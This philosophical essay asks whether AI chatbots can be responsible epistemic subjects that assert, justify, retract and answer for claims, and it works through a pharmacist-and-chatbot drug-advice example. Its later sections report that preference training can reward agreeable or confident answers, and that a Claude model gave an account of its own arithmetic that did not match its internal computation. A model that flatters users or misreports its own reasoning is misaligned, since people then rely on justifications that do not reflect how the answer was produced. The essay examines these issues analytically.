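# AI systems as responsible epistemic subjects: giving reasons for claims, retracting them and owning them over time

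## What it means to answer for a claim

A responsible epistemic subject is a speaker that answers for what it says. Philosophers use "epistemic subject" for any being or system that can hold claims about what is true, revise them and be assessed for them. Roughly, such a subject is responsible if others can ask it for reasons, press it about inconsistency and hold it to what it said earlier. Adult humans are the standard case, and until recently nothing else could converse fluently enough to raise the question of whether it was a responsible subject too.

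People now go to chatbots for personal and quite specialised advice. Chatbots run on language models, systems that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI wrote about 9% of US news articles in whole or in part. They call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues goals to do with knowledge without sustained human input, and changes what other people know by doing so. They set aside whether such a system has justified beliefs, because its effects on people are what matter for safety. That is reasonable for their purposes, but somebody who has just had advice from a chatbot may also want to know whether anyone or anything answers for it.

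### The pharmacist and the chatbot

A patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, has a sore back and asks her pharmacist whether she can also take ibuprofen. The pharmacist says she can. At home, she asks a chatbot the same question and gets the same answer.

Both conversations then go the same way. She asks why, and is told that the two drugs do different jobs in the body. She objects that a few minutes earlier, when they were discussing her back, the same speaker said anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The speaker then corrects the advice. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and taking both for a long time can be hard on the kidneys, so she should try paracetamol instead. A week later she returns to the counter and to the chatbot, and asks what the advice was, what it was based on and whether it still holds.

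The patient's "why?" is a request for reasons, which can be of two kinds. A justifying reason is something that counts in favour of the claim being true, such as a fact about how the drugs behave together. An explanatory reason is what led the speaker to make the claim, such as a chart on the wall or the length of the queue. The patient mostly wants the justifying kind, because she has to decide whether to take the tablet. But if the pharmacist guessed and then recited something plausible from a textbook, the patient has learned less about the pharmacist's reliability than she thinks.

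A speaker who makes a claim commits to defending it or giving it up when someone objects. Retraction withdraws both the claim and the commitment. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal treatment of the ethics of retraction, starts from the rule that nobody can unsay an utterance, so an honest error never becomes a lie afterwards. An apology alone is not a retraction, since a pharmacist can say she is sorry and still leave her advice standing. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that apologies in chatbot replies work mainly as social repair and do not reliably signal a changed claim.

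The return visit calls for what one might call a diachronic self-account, in which the speaker explains which claims it has made over time, why it made them, and which it still holds. The pharmacist can meet this standard without a perfect memory. It is enough for her to say "If I told you that, I was wrong," provided she treats last week's advice as hers to correct.

### Why being right is not enough

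Suppose the first answer had been correct. It is tempting to think that the rest would then be politeness.

A good thermometer is nearly always correct, but nobody asks it to justify a reading. If it shows 40 degrees in a cold room, people conclude that it is broken and replace it. They would do the same if it announced the temperature through a loudspeaker. A witness, by contrast, offers testimony, which is an assertion put to others as a ground for believing it. To assert something is to say that it is so in a way that makes the speaker liable to be asked for reasons. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Edward Hinchman similarly argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that the teller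 takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief.

A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, gives the example of a man who gets up from the couch and heads to the fridge, obviously for another beer. Anyone watching has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he says that there is beer in the fridge, he also makes himself responsible for their believing it. The reviewer accepts this difference but objects to how Moran describes it, because an assurance is also evidence in the ordinary sense of the word, though of a distinctive kind. That seems right, but it weakens Moran's point only a little. If the fridge turns out to be empty, the watchers can complain to the man only if he told them there was beer in it.

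For the patient the difference is practical. Suppose a source of drug advice is right 95 times in 100. She can't know from that figure whether the advice she received is among the five wrong answers. If the source can give reasons, she can find out by checking them against her own case, including her kidneys, her age and the other tablets she takes. A thermometer can't give reasons, so someone has to check it against a second thermometer. Being responsible doesn't make a speaker more accurate than an instrument. A conscientious pharmacist can be wrong more often than a good database, and on many questions a sensible person would choose the database.

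### Attributable, answerable, accountable

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "responsible", attributability and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* traces the distinction to an exchange in the 1990s between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf had argued that tracing an action to a person's "real self" yields only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied that conduct is attributable to a person when it reveals what she values, while she is accountable for it when others may demand better of her and treat her adversely if she falls short. Because adverse treatment has to be fair, accountability may carry conditions that attributability does not.

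Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability as a separate conception of responsibility. To be answerable is to be open to assessment for the reasons one takes to justify what one did. The pharmacist's bad advice is attributable to her if it shows her to be, say, a careless person. She is answerable for it if it makes sense to ask what she thought justified it. She is accountable for it if the patient may resent her or the regulator may take action against her licence.

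Shoemaker developed the scheme in a 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. As Talbert (2016) explains in a review, the book ties attributability to character, answerability to judgment and accountability to regard for others. An answerable agent can face the question "why this rather than that?", so she must be able to see the case for the other option. An accountable agent needs some capacity for empathy, because people who blame a wrongdoer in anger demand that she grasp what she has done to someone. An agent can meet the conditions for one kind of responsibility without fully meeting those for another. Shoemaker holds that a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him even though he has serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons. He also holds that some people with mild intellectual disabilities may be accountable without being fully answerable.

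Angela Smith (2012), replying to the 2011 article with the same main title, thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it, and that demand makes sense only for things that reflect one's judgments about reasons. A person can't justify her height, so someone who asks her "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for an explanation. Beliefs do reflect such judgments, so a debate about moral conduct also applies to a claim about tablets. The speaker need not remember her reasons or ever have consciously gone through them. She only needs to have had reasons that she can reasonably be expected to defend, so a pharmacist who has forgotten last week's conversation can still be answerable for what she said in it.

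Smith also argues that to call someone irrational is to ask them to reconsider the judgments behind two conflicting attitudes, because those judgments cannot both be correct. Someone might fear spiders but sincerely deny that they are dangerous. It would be odd to ask him to justify the conflict itself, since he presumably never judged it good to hold conflicting attitudes. The patient who quotes the earlier remark about blood pressure is asking for the same kind of reconsideration.

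Much of the dispute over accountability concerns two stories Shoemaker tells about a couple named George and Martha. In one, George ignores Martha's hints and gives her carnations every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has been having affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes the first George to be merely answerable and the second to be accountable. Smith changes the carnation story so that Martha finally loses her temper. George's behavior is the same as before, so it would be strange if her outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith thinks the affairs differ from the original carnation story in how serious George's failure is. Her objection works well against the pair of stories, but less well against the later book, where the distinction between answerability and accountability depends on a capacity of the agent and not on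 anyone's reaction.

The disagreement matters for machines because, if Shoemaker is right, a chatbot might conceivably be answerable, with reasons open to assessment, even though blaming it would make no sense. On Smith's view, anything answerable is already a candidate for blame, though she allows that legal punishment may have further conditions. Talbert points out that people feel angry blame towards the dead and towards committed mafiosi, from whom they expect no acknowledgement, so perhaps blame does not need a responsive target. Whichever view is right, answerability is worth distinguishing from blame, because asking for reasons and imposing a penalty are different acts, even if a single condition makes both appropriate.

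### What arguing with someone takes for granted

Peter Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", which shaped much of this literature, distinguished two reasons for not blaming someone. A person who injures someone by accident has an excuse, but others can still demand consideration from him. Very young children are exempt because nobody can reasonably demand full consideration from them. People take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards exempt agents, and manage or train them rather than argue with them.

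In "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked what people must assume about each other for arguing over what is true to have any point. One assumption is that there are norms about what a person ought to believe, given the evidence. Another is that the other party can recognise what those norms require in the case at hand. She must also be able to change her mind because the evidence goes against her. Without any one of these assumptions, one could still try to change what she says, but that would hardly be arguing. Pettit and Smith concluded that anyone who treats people as partners in argument is committed to regarding them as responsible and free believers, and they made a parallel case for desire. This means assuming that people can respond to evidence, not that they always do. A pharmacist who brushes off a good objection because she is tired could have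 done better, which is why the patient can fault her.

The patient who types "but you said earlier that..." is treating the chatbot as a partner in argument, but she may be mistaken, since assuming it has that capacity does not create it. Work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a way to check. They observe that a hypnotised man would behave the same no matter what reasons there were. Responsible action, they think, comes from a process that responds to reasons in an understandable pattern, so if one reason is enough to move it, a stronger one should be too. Applied to claims, this means looking at what makes a speaker change position. The patient's remark about blood pressure was a real reason to reconsider. If she had only typed "are you sure?" three times and received the same correction, it would have been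 much weaker evidence that the chatbot responds to reasons.

Researchers disagree about whether the right pattern would be sufficient. Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that it would not, because testimony requires standing behind one's words, which requires moral agency. They draw on Robert Brandom's picture of conversation as keeping score of who is committed to what. Miller, by contrast, argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* (2023) that if language models can make real scientific contributions, they can bear responsibility for their errors.

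### How a language model produces and remembers text

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters; Miller puts the count in the hundreds of billions. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. This training stores a great deal of information about the world in the weights, as Marchal and colleagues note, and people can draw it out by asking questions. The information isn't stored as separate facts, each with its source attached.

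The model's weights don't change when the patient types her question. The model processes its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including the conversation so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. Suppose a reply has a 0.8 probability of approving the combination and a 0.2 probability of warning against it. If ten patients type the same words in separate conversations, the chance that all ten get the same verdict is about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power, plus a negligible amount for ten warnings). Developers can make the software pick the most likely token every time, but chat products usually keep some randomness.

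After the first round of training, developers fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights further for a narrower purpose. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first model's weights so that the second model scores its answers higher. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it is confident or pleasant, or because it agrees with them, and the method does not by itself separate these reasons.

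Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, so it can change the answer, and to a reader it looks like a person thinking aloud. When a user asks why the model made a claim, the model generates its explanation by the same procedure that generated the claim. The explanation can read like a person's reasons, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches what produced the claim. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

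Marchal and colleagues describe current models as having limited memory, which matters when the patient returns. If she reopens the old conversation, as much of its text as fits goes back into the context. If she starts a new one, last week's exchange is absent unless the product has a memory feature, which typically saves notes or retrieves passages from old conversations and inserts them into the new context. The inserted text might include a note that she takes lisinopril but omit the retraction.

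It is also unclear who, or what, she has come back to. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, and a company runs it in a very large number of conversations at once. The version that approved her ibuprofen may, in the same minute, have told another patient not to take it. By the following week, the company may be running a different version under the same product name.

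## Whether a machine's statement is an assertion

The pharmacist and the chatbot produced the same sentence, "You can take ibuprofen with your lisinopril." Whether both asserted it depends on what asserting involves beyond producing a sentence that is true or false. Much of the debate about machines draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that to assert something is to make a move in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons.

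### Keeping score

On Brandom's account, people in a conversation keep score of each speaker's commitments and of which ones she is entitled to. She can earn an entitlement by giving reasons, but people usually grant it until somebody objects. An assertion adds a commitment to the speaker's score and permits her hearers to use the claim in their own reasoning. If a pharmacist tells a patient that she can take ibuprofen, and the patient's husband asks how she knows, she can refer him to the pharmacist.

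Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's example of copper in *The Testimony Gap* to explain how each commitment brings others with it. Someone who says that a thing is wholly copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and ought to deny that it is wholly aluminium. She can still say that it is wholly both, though nothing can be, but she breaks a rule by doing so. For Brandom, understanding the word "copper" consists in knowing which further claims its use requires and which it excludes.

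The pharmacist's advice changes her score like this:

| What happens | What she now has to defend | What she can't consistently add | Her entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says "You can take ibuprofen with your lisinopril" | That the combination is safe for this patient, and so that ibuprofen won't undo the work of the lisinopril | "Ibuprofen will make your lisinopril less effective" | Granted, because she is a pharmacist and nobody has objected |
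| The patient asks why, and she says the drugs do different jobs | The advice, and the claim about different jobs | "The two drugs do the same thing" | Shaky, because drugs with different jobs can still interfere with each other |
| The patient reminds her that she said such painkillers can raise blood pressure | The advice and the earlier remark together | "There's nothing to explain here" | In doubt until she reconciles the two claims or drops one |
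| She corrects herself and suggests paracetamol | That ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, and that paracetamol is the better choice | "Go ahead with the ibuprofen" | Lost for the old advice, granted for the new until the next question |

The patient's reminder doesn't prove that the pharmacist contradicted herself. A painkiller might raise blood pressure slightly and still be fine for two days, so she could keep both claims if she explained how they fit. Whether they fit depends on facts about the drugs and can't be settled by logic alone, which is why Brandom calls this kind of incompatibility "material".

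Some of the consequences of a claim are actions. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child can say the words but doesn't understand what they mean. Similarly, if the pharmacist approved the combination and then refused to sell the patient ibuprofen, the patient would wonder what the approval had meant.

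A speaker also can't set her own score. A woman may think of herself as a good chess player, but whether she has that standing depends on players whose judgment she accepts. In Brandom's later work, this recognition must be mutual. The patient who types "but you said earlier" is keeping score for the chatbot, which provides recognition in one direction only.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) concludes that when a person converses with an AI system, only the person is a speaker. Only people enforce correctness and bear accountability, and they decide what standing an output has. Fenoglio thinks that no test of a model's behaviour could show otherwise, because whether something has commitments depends on its position in a practice where others can challenge it, withdraw its entitlements and make it bear the consequences. This would explain why becoming more capable doesn't make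 a model a speaker, but it leaves unclear what would. Fenoglio allows that future institutions might put a machine in the right position, but if they could do so without changing the machine, holding that position would seem to mean rather little.

### The testimony gap

Ethicists speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm, cannot itself be responsible, and no person had enough control over it to take the blame fairly. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a similar gap opens when a machine produces a claim. Their argument has five steps:

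1. To assert something is to perform an act, in which the speaker takes responsibility for justifying a claim to others.
2. Only a moral agent, whom others can hold responsible for what it does, can perform such an act.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. So a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

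The argument relies only on the premise that machines are not moral agents, which most writers on AI ethics already accept. Sparrow and Flenady also give their own reason for the premise. They think holding someone responsible makes sense only if it makes sense to suppose that she feels remorse, that others could punish her, and that others could feel remorse for treating her unjustly. People watch a face and listen to a voice to tell remorse from irritation at being found out. Something that looks like a filing cabinet has no face, and no amount of behaviour could settle whether it felt remorse or was only pretending. Sparrow and Flenady argue that the distinction between real and pretended remorse therefore has no content in its case.

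Sparrow and Flenady intend this as a point about how the concepts work, in the manner of Wittgenstein, and they admit that it is controversial. One objection is that people often judge remorse from letters. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a letter-writer has a face which the reader might one day see, but this reply seems to rely heavily on a meeting that may never happen.

Sparrow and Flenady's other main example is Brandom's parrot, which has been trained to squawk "That is red!" and reliably does so when it sees something red. A person who says the same words commits herself to the thing being coloured and not green. The parrot makes no such commitments, so it labels red things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady claim that AI outputs are like the squawks and lack any conceptual content.

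The comparison with a parrot suits a thermometer better than a chatbot, because the parrot can't answer when asked whether the red thing is coloured. Sparrow and Flenady know that ChatGPT could already answer such questions, at least sometimes, when they were writing. They reply in a footnote that it couldn't stop when a traffic light turned red, or be responsible for failing to stop. But stopping at a light is an engineering problem, and the same paper mentions driverless vehicles. If someone connected a language model to a car that stopped at red lights, and the model could explain why the car had stopped, only the point about responsibility would remain.

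### From moral to epistemic responsibility

The argument that machines can't make assertions depends on inferring that they can't take responsibility for a claim because nobody can hold them morally responsible. In Brandom's account of assertion, taking responsibility means owing others a justification, which is close to what Shoemaker calls answerability. The agreement in AI ethics that machines can't be held responsible is mostly about blame, punishment and compensation, which belong to accountability. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by pointing out that people treat assertions as open to moral assessment. People praise and criticise each other's claims, feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, and punish professionals for gross errors.

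All of this is true of people, but it shows only that the two kinds of responsibility usually occur together. Suppose that Shoemaker's psychopath has no capacity for remorse at all. If he tells a fellow passenger that the train leaves at six, she can ask how he knows. If she shows him a timetable with a different time, she can expect him to withdraw the claim. His lack of remorse doesn't affect what she can ask or expect of him here. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that he can at least suffer if someone punishes him, but they would then need a separate argument that only something capable of suffering can owe anyone a reason.

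In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) distinguishes two senses in which norms can apply to something. In the thin sense, they apply to anything whose output people can mark as correct or incorrect. The stronger sense also involves accountability and justification. Keshet says that a thermometer with a wrong reading is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. He argues that language models have no commitments of their own because they lack intentional states that mean anything to the models themselves.

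The chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen is hard to treat like a thermometer's wrong reading. Nothing in the network had broken, and the patient got a better answer by pointing out a conflict, without repairing anything, which is roughly how one corrects a mistaken person. It would take experiments to find out whether the chatbot responded to her remark as a reason. But the exchange does suggest that a system might be open to requests for justification without being open to blame, and Keshet's stronger sense does not separate the two.

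*If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023) recounts how *Nature* and two bodies concerned with publishing standards opposed listing ChatGPT as an author on the ground that an AI "cannot take responsibility", even if its contribution is genuine. Miller also links language to responsibility but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues for holding models responsible for their errors, starting from the idea that contributing to science takes genuine use of language, and concludes that models able to contribute meet the criteria for scientific authorship.

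Sambrotta also thinks this position is unstable, but he rejects its claim that machines use language. He argues that using language means following rules of inference, and that only someone whom others hold to account can learn to follow them. Since nobody can hold today's machines to account, they aren't really using language. Miller agrees that language use and responsibility go together, but concludes that machines are responsible because they use language. He has to explain why contributing to science requires language, since a telescope contributes a good deal without it. Sambrotta's argument depends on showing that nobody can hold a machine to account, and the reason he gives is that machines cannot appreciate reward or punishment.

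### Whether a sanction has to hurt

Schlangen (2025) also ties commitments to consequences, in lecture slides that draw on Brandom. He holds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences for the person who made it, which may range from mild annoyance to loss of status or even freedom. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for anything that can assert. It must produce outputs with a descriptive function and, in line with Schlangen's view, those it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

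An output has a descriptive function if, roughly, its purpose is to be accurate. After pre-training, the first round of training, a model's function is to continue text in a statistically likely way. Given the patient's question, it might produce a correct answer, a popular myth or another question like those people post on health forums. Any of these could count as success, so Butlin and Viebahn hold that purely pre-trained models fail the requirement. Developers can then fine-tune a model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which is roughly how well evidence supports its statements. The outputs of such a model may have a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction the model.

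According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), sanctioning on this view means that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and fine-tuning on human ratings arguably makes it somewhat sensitive to this. To show that these two conditions are not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users have pressed a button a certain number of times to report wrong readings. It still doesn't seem to be asserting anything, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. The chatbots they discuss are two early ones, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes their verdict that these systems have no interests of their own, so nothing can be good or bad for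 them either.

User ratings are poor candidates for sanctions. When the patient clicks a thumbs-down button, the weights of the model that approved the ibuprofen don't change. The company may use her rating in later training, but that produces a new model version, and at some point the company stops running the old one. One could say that she is sanctioning the product, which keeps its name and reputation through many versions, as a newspaper does through many editors. That better explains how losing credibility could be a sanction. But the company would be the one to suffer, as a newspaper's owners and staff do when readers desert it.

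Retraining changes how later versions of a system behave. Sambrotta thinks responsibility requires something like this, since people must in principle be able to teach a system by sanctioning its errors. But the recalibrating thermometer also changes after complaints, so being sanctioned must involve more than changing. Sparrow and Flenady distinguish punishment, which they link to suffering, from rehabilitation, and retraining looks much more like rehabilitation.

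A speaker can arguably be sanctioned without feeling it. A pharmacist whose customers have quietly stopped believing her may never notice, but she has still lost something, because they no longer take her word for anything. A drug manufacturer that publishes false safety claims can lose its licence to sell, which is bad for the company even though a company has no feelings. But perhaps only the people behind the company lose, in which case this example gives the claim less support.

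Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn suggest a system would probably need to be conscious, or else to care about some properties of itself or its environment, to be open to sanctions. A lot depends on what counts as caring. Suppose a system pursues a goal that it can reach only if people believe it, such as getting a hospital to change a dosing rule. Losing credibility would frustrate that goal. If this counts as caring, people can sanction machines that feel nothing. If the goal has to matter to the system in some richer sense, whether machines can assert depends on whether they can have a welfare, which no theory of assertion will settle.

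### Toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are neither full asserters nor mere instruments. Chatbots resemble asserters in that part of their job is to inform people, and they can switch between presenting things as facts and other modes, such as fiction. People who complain that a model "hallucinates", or presents falsehoods as facts, are assuming that some outputs present things as facts and that others, such as a short story the user requested, don't. Unlike talking clocks, chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw what they have produced, at least to some degree. But there are doubts about whether they understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, can follow what a listener is thinking, and stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

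Williams and Bayne reply that all these capacities come in degrees, as small children show. A toddler who has been to the zoo is asked about her day and answers "Zoo!" She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but she may have only a confused idea of what the word means. Another child calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur and learns his mistake when an adult corrects him. Williams and Bayne call such children proto-asserters, by analogy with a child who can take a few hesitant steps, and put chatbots in the same category.

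Williams and Bayne suggest that a model might partly understand words from their connections with other words, as a blind person can partly understand "red". As evidence of something like belief, they cite a 2024 experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two LLaMA models, which newer models have long since replaced. Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the networks' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. They made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting the activity along those patterns. Findings from the same period on whether models could reason about other people's thoughts were much less encouraging, but Williams and Bayne answer that children under three may not be able to do that either. They say the recalibrating thermometer doesn't qualify as a proto-asserter because it can't explain its readings or switch between modes,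 and has nothing like beliefs.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that something can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree". They have a point, because the capacities behind assertion could develop gradually while the commitment remained all or nothing, as a learner's driving improves gradually but she either has a licence or doesn't. Whether the commitment has been made matters more to the patient than how developed the capacities are, because she wants to know whether she can act on the answer and refer her husband to whoever gave it. Adults who are unsure whether to rely on what a toddler says check anything important with somebody else.

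Toddlers and chatbots also fall short of full assertion in different ways. A chatbot can discuss kidney function at length and may have nothing to lose by being wrong. A three-year-old who has seen a spider in the bath minds a great deal if nobody believes her, though Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for young children in any robust sense. They say that toddlers and chatbots have different profiles and that toddlers are plausibly closer to full assertion. Still, a single label for both hides the difference that matters most to Butlin and Viebahn, which is whether the speaker has something to lose.

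Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more willing to credit machines with speech. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they suggest that theories of assertion are too closely modelled on accidental features of human communication. They predict that philosophers who abstract away from these features will find a notion of "saying" that fits machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop the new theory nor show that it would be better than the old ones. Cappelen and Dever also hold that machine outputs have meaningful content, which Sparrow and Flenady deny. Even if a chatbot's sentence has content, it might not be an assertion. A railway timetable, for example, has content and can be wrong, but nobody expects it to give reasons for the times it lists.

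Löhr argues that people can describe conversations with chatbots only in terms that imply commitments. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to the public at large, to be right. Löhr imagines a home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns its owner's habits. If it wrongly announces that the sun is shining, the owner can't fairly hold Amazon to that remark, and nobody else seems to be responsible for it. So either the assistant hasn't really said anything, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that covers the assistant. Löhr prefers the broader notion. But everyday language may be looser than he supposes, since people report that the clock says noon without feeling that it owes them anything when it is wrong.

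### Believing a machine without taking its word

The patient can have good grounds for believing the chatbot even if it asserts nothing. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. He borrows Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and an indicator, which people can get information from without being told anything. On the instrument view, a chatbot's answer supports a belief to the extent that such answers reliably match the facts. Courts face a related question when they decide whether machine output can be hearsay.

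Sparrow and Flenady accept most of what the instrument view claims, although they hold that machine outputs taken by themselves give no reason for belief. They report without objection Brandom's view that one may infer from the parrot's squawk that there is something red nearby. They also accept that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something and form beliefs accordingly, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. But they deny that she may use the machine's sentence as a premise on the machine's authority, as she could with the pharmacist's.

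If a chatbot's statement is treated as an instrument reading rather than an assertion, the user has to work out how reliable it is for her question. In an invented example, 80% of the drug combinations people ask about are safe, and a chatbot approves 98% of the safe ones and 15% of the unsafe ones. It gives the right verdict about 95% of the time, and about 96% of the combinations it approves are safe (0.784 out of 0.814). But if only 30% of the combinations of a blood-pressure drug with an anti-inflammatory are safe, then with the same error rates only about 74% of the approvals in that group are safe (0.294 out of 0.399). The patient sees the same words in either case. To use them as an instrument reading, she has to know which group her question belongs to and how reliable the chatbot is for that group, whereas a pharmacist would be responsible for working that out for her.

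Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (not the Miller who wrote about authorship) doubt that the difference between a person and a machine is so great. Almotahari quotes their example of an airport loudspeaker. They ask why, if an employee's announcement is an assertion, the same announcement from a computer is not. It has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way.

Almotahari argues that assertion, when it goes well, is cooperative. The speaker takes her listener's purpose into account and acts on it, an attitude he calls discursive respect. In a joint project this respect must be mutual, because otherwise one party would be free-riding on the other. He holds that people owe present-day language models no such respect, so the models can't have it for people. He concludes that they can't be cooperative speakers and therefore can't assert.

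This order of argument is odd, because it would be more natural to find out how a system treats its users before asking what they owe it. A system could be strongly disposed to work out what the patient needs and fit its answer to that, yet on Almotahari's view it would still lack discursive respect unless she owed it something in return. Someone who finds that implausible will probably conclude that the relevant kind of cooperation doesn't always create an obligation.

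Moran's account of testimony as assurance answers the loudspeaker question more simply. A recorded announcement can convey the airport's assurance if the airport takes responsibility for its truth. *Getting Told and Being Believed* contrasts speech with a footprint, which becomes worse evidence once the person who finds it learns that somebody left it to make her believe something. The pharmacist also means the patient to believe her, and the patient knows it, but the patient can still rely on the advice because the pharmacist openly takes responsibility for its truth.

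If a chatbot can't give such an assurance, its training matters more, because raters may have favoured answers that sounded convincing. The patient then has some of the same reason for suspicion as the person who found the footprint, and no one's assurance to offset it. She would do well to read the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet, which names the manufacturer.

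## Giving reasons when asked

Whether or not a chatbot can assert anything, the patient can ask it why she may take ibuprofen, and it will give reasons. To judge those reasons, she needs to know what she was asking for. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has worked this out for belief, and most of her account also applies to claims.

### Settling a question

People can't choose to believe something in the way that they can choose to raise a hand, yet they criticise each other's beliefs all the time. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, argues that people can be responsible for their beliefs even though believing isn't voluntary in this way. To believe that the butler did it, she argues, is to have settled the question of whether he did. Others can rightly ask the believer for the reasons, if any, that settled it, and this is what Hieronymi means by being answerable. If the believer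 comes to see that her reasons are inadequate, she will give up the belief, so far as she is rational.

The words "if any" allow for bad answers. Hieronymi builds on Elizabeth Anscombe's example of asking how much money a man has in his pocket. "None" answers the question, while "I have no pockets" rejects its false assumption. Likewise, a pharmacist who says "No particular reason, I just think it's fine" has answered, though badly. Hieronymi allows that even "There is a reason, but I can't remember it" might be adequate in some settings.

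Some considerations don't count as an answer when someone asks for the reasons behind a claim. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, imagines a terrible liar whose life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent. Believing in his innocence would save her life, which is an excellent reason to want the belief but has no bearing on whether he did it. She can find that reason convincing without believing him innocent. Similarly, a chatbot may produce approving answers partly because raters preferred them during training. At best this shows that such answers are popular, which gives a user asking about her kidneys no reason to believe them.

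One might object that people often believe things they haven't settled, as when someone thinks the chemist's is open but wouldn't bet on it. Hieronymi can reply that by "settling" she means only having the belief, though the word then explains less than it seemed to. The objection matters less for claims, because a pharmacist who flatly says "You can take ibuprofen" presents the matter as settled even if she is unsure.

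A language model may be asked for its reasons when it has no settled view. Suppose again that a model would approve the combination in eight conversations out of ten and warn against it in the other two. Each reply reads as if the model had settled whether the combination is safe, but it is hard to say that it has. The true response to "why do you think so?" might then be closer to "I don't have a settled view" than to any list of reasons.

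### A good reason that wasn't the reason

On Hieronymi's account, "why do you believe that?" is a request for the justifying reasons that the believer herself relied on, not for an account of how the belief came about. If the pharmacist approved the combination because she misread a chart, but says that the two drugs do different jobs, she gives a reason for her claim but falsely implies that it convinced her. People rarely separate the justifying reason from the explanatory one because they expect a single answer to supply both.

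*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an unusually clear case of a model's explanation not matching how it reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, followed the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

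This is a faultless justification, since anyone can carry the 1 and confirm that the sum is 95, but it appears to be false as an explanation of how the model got the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums directly, without such examples. The company also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore better than the evidence that nothing like carrying happened alongside them.

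### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

If the patient asks "Why?" after the chatbot has approved the ibuprofen, the explanation comes about like this:

1. The software draws "Yes", which has a probability of, say, 0.8, and the model completes a reply that fits it.
2. The patient types "Why?", so the context now contains her original question, the reply and the new question.
3. The model computes what text is likely to come next. Explanations of a "yes" normally consist of points in its favour, so this one does too.

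If the software had drawn "No", the model would probably have written an equally fluent case against ibuprofen. A complete explanation of the approval would have to mention the random draw, even though the draw has no bearing on blood pressure.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats Sarkar's argument that models have no access to information about the process that produces their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. This may be slightly too strong, because a network producing an explanation can still draw on intermediate results from its processing of the earlier text, and these may contain some trace of what led to the answer. But people who rate explanations can't see those traces, so they can only reward an explanation for how it reads.

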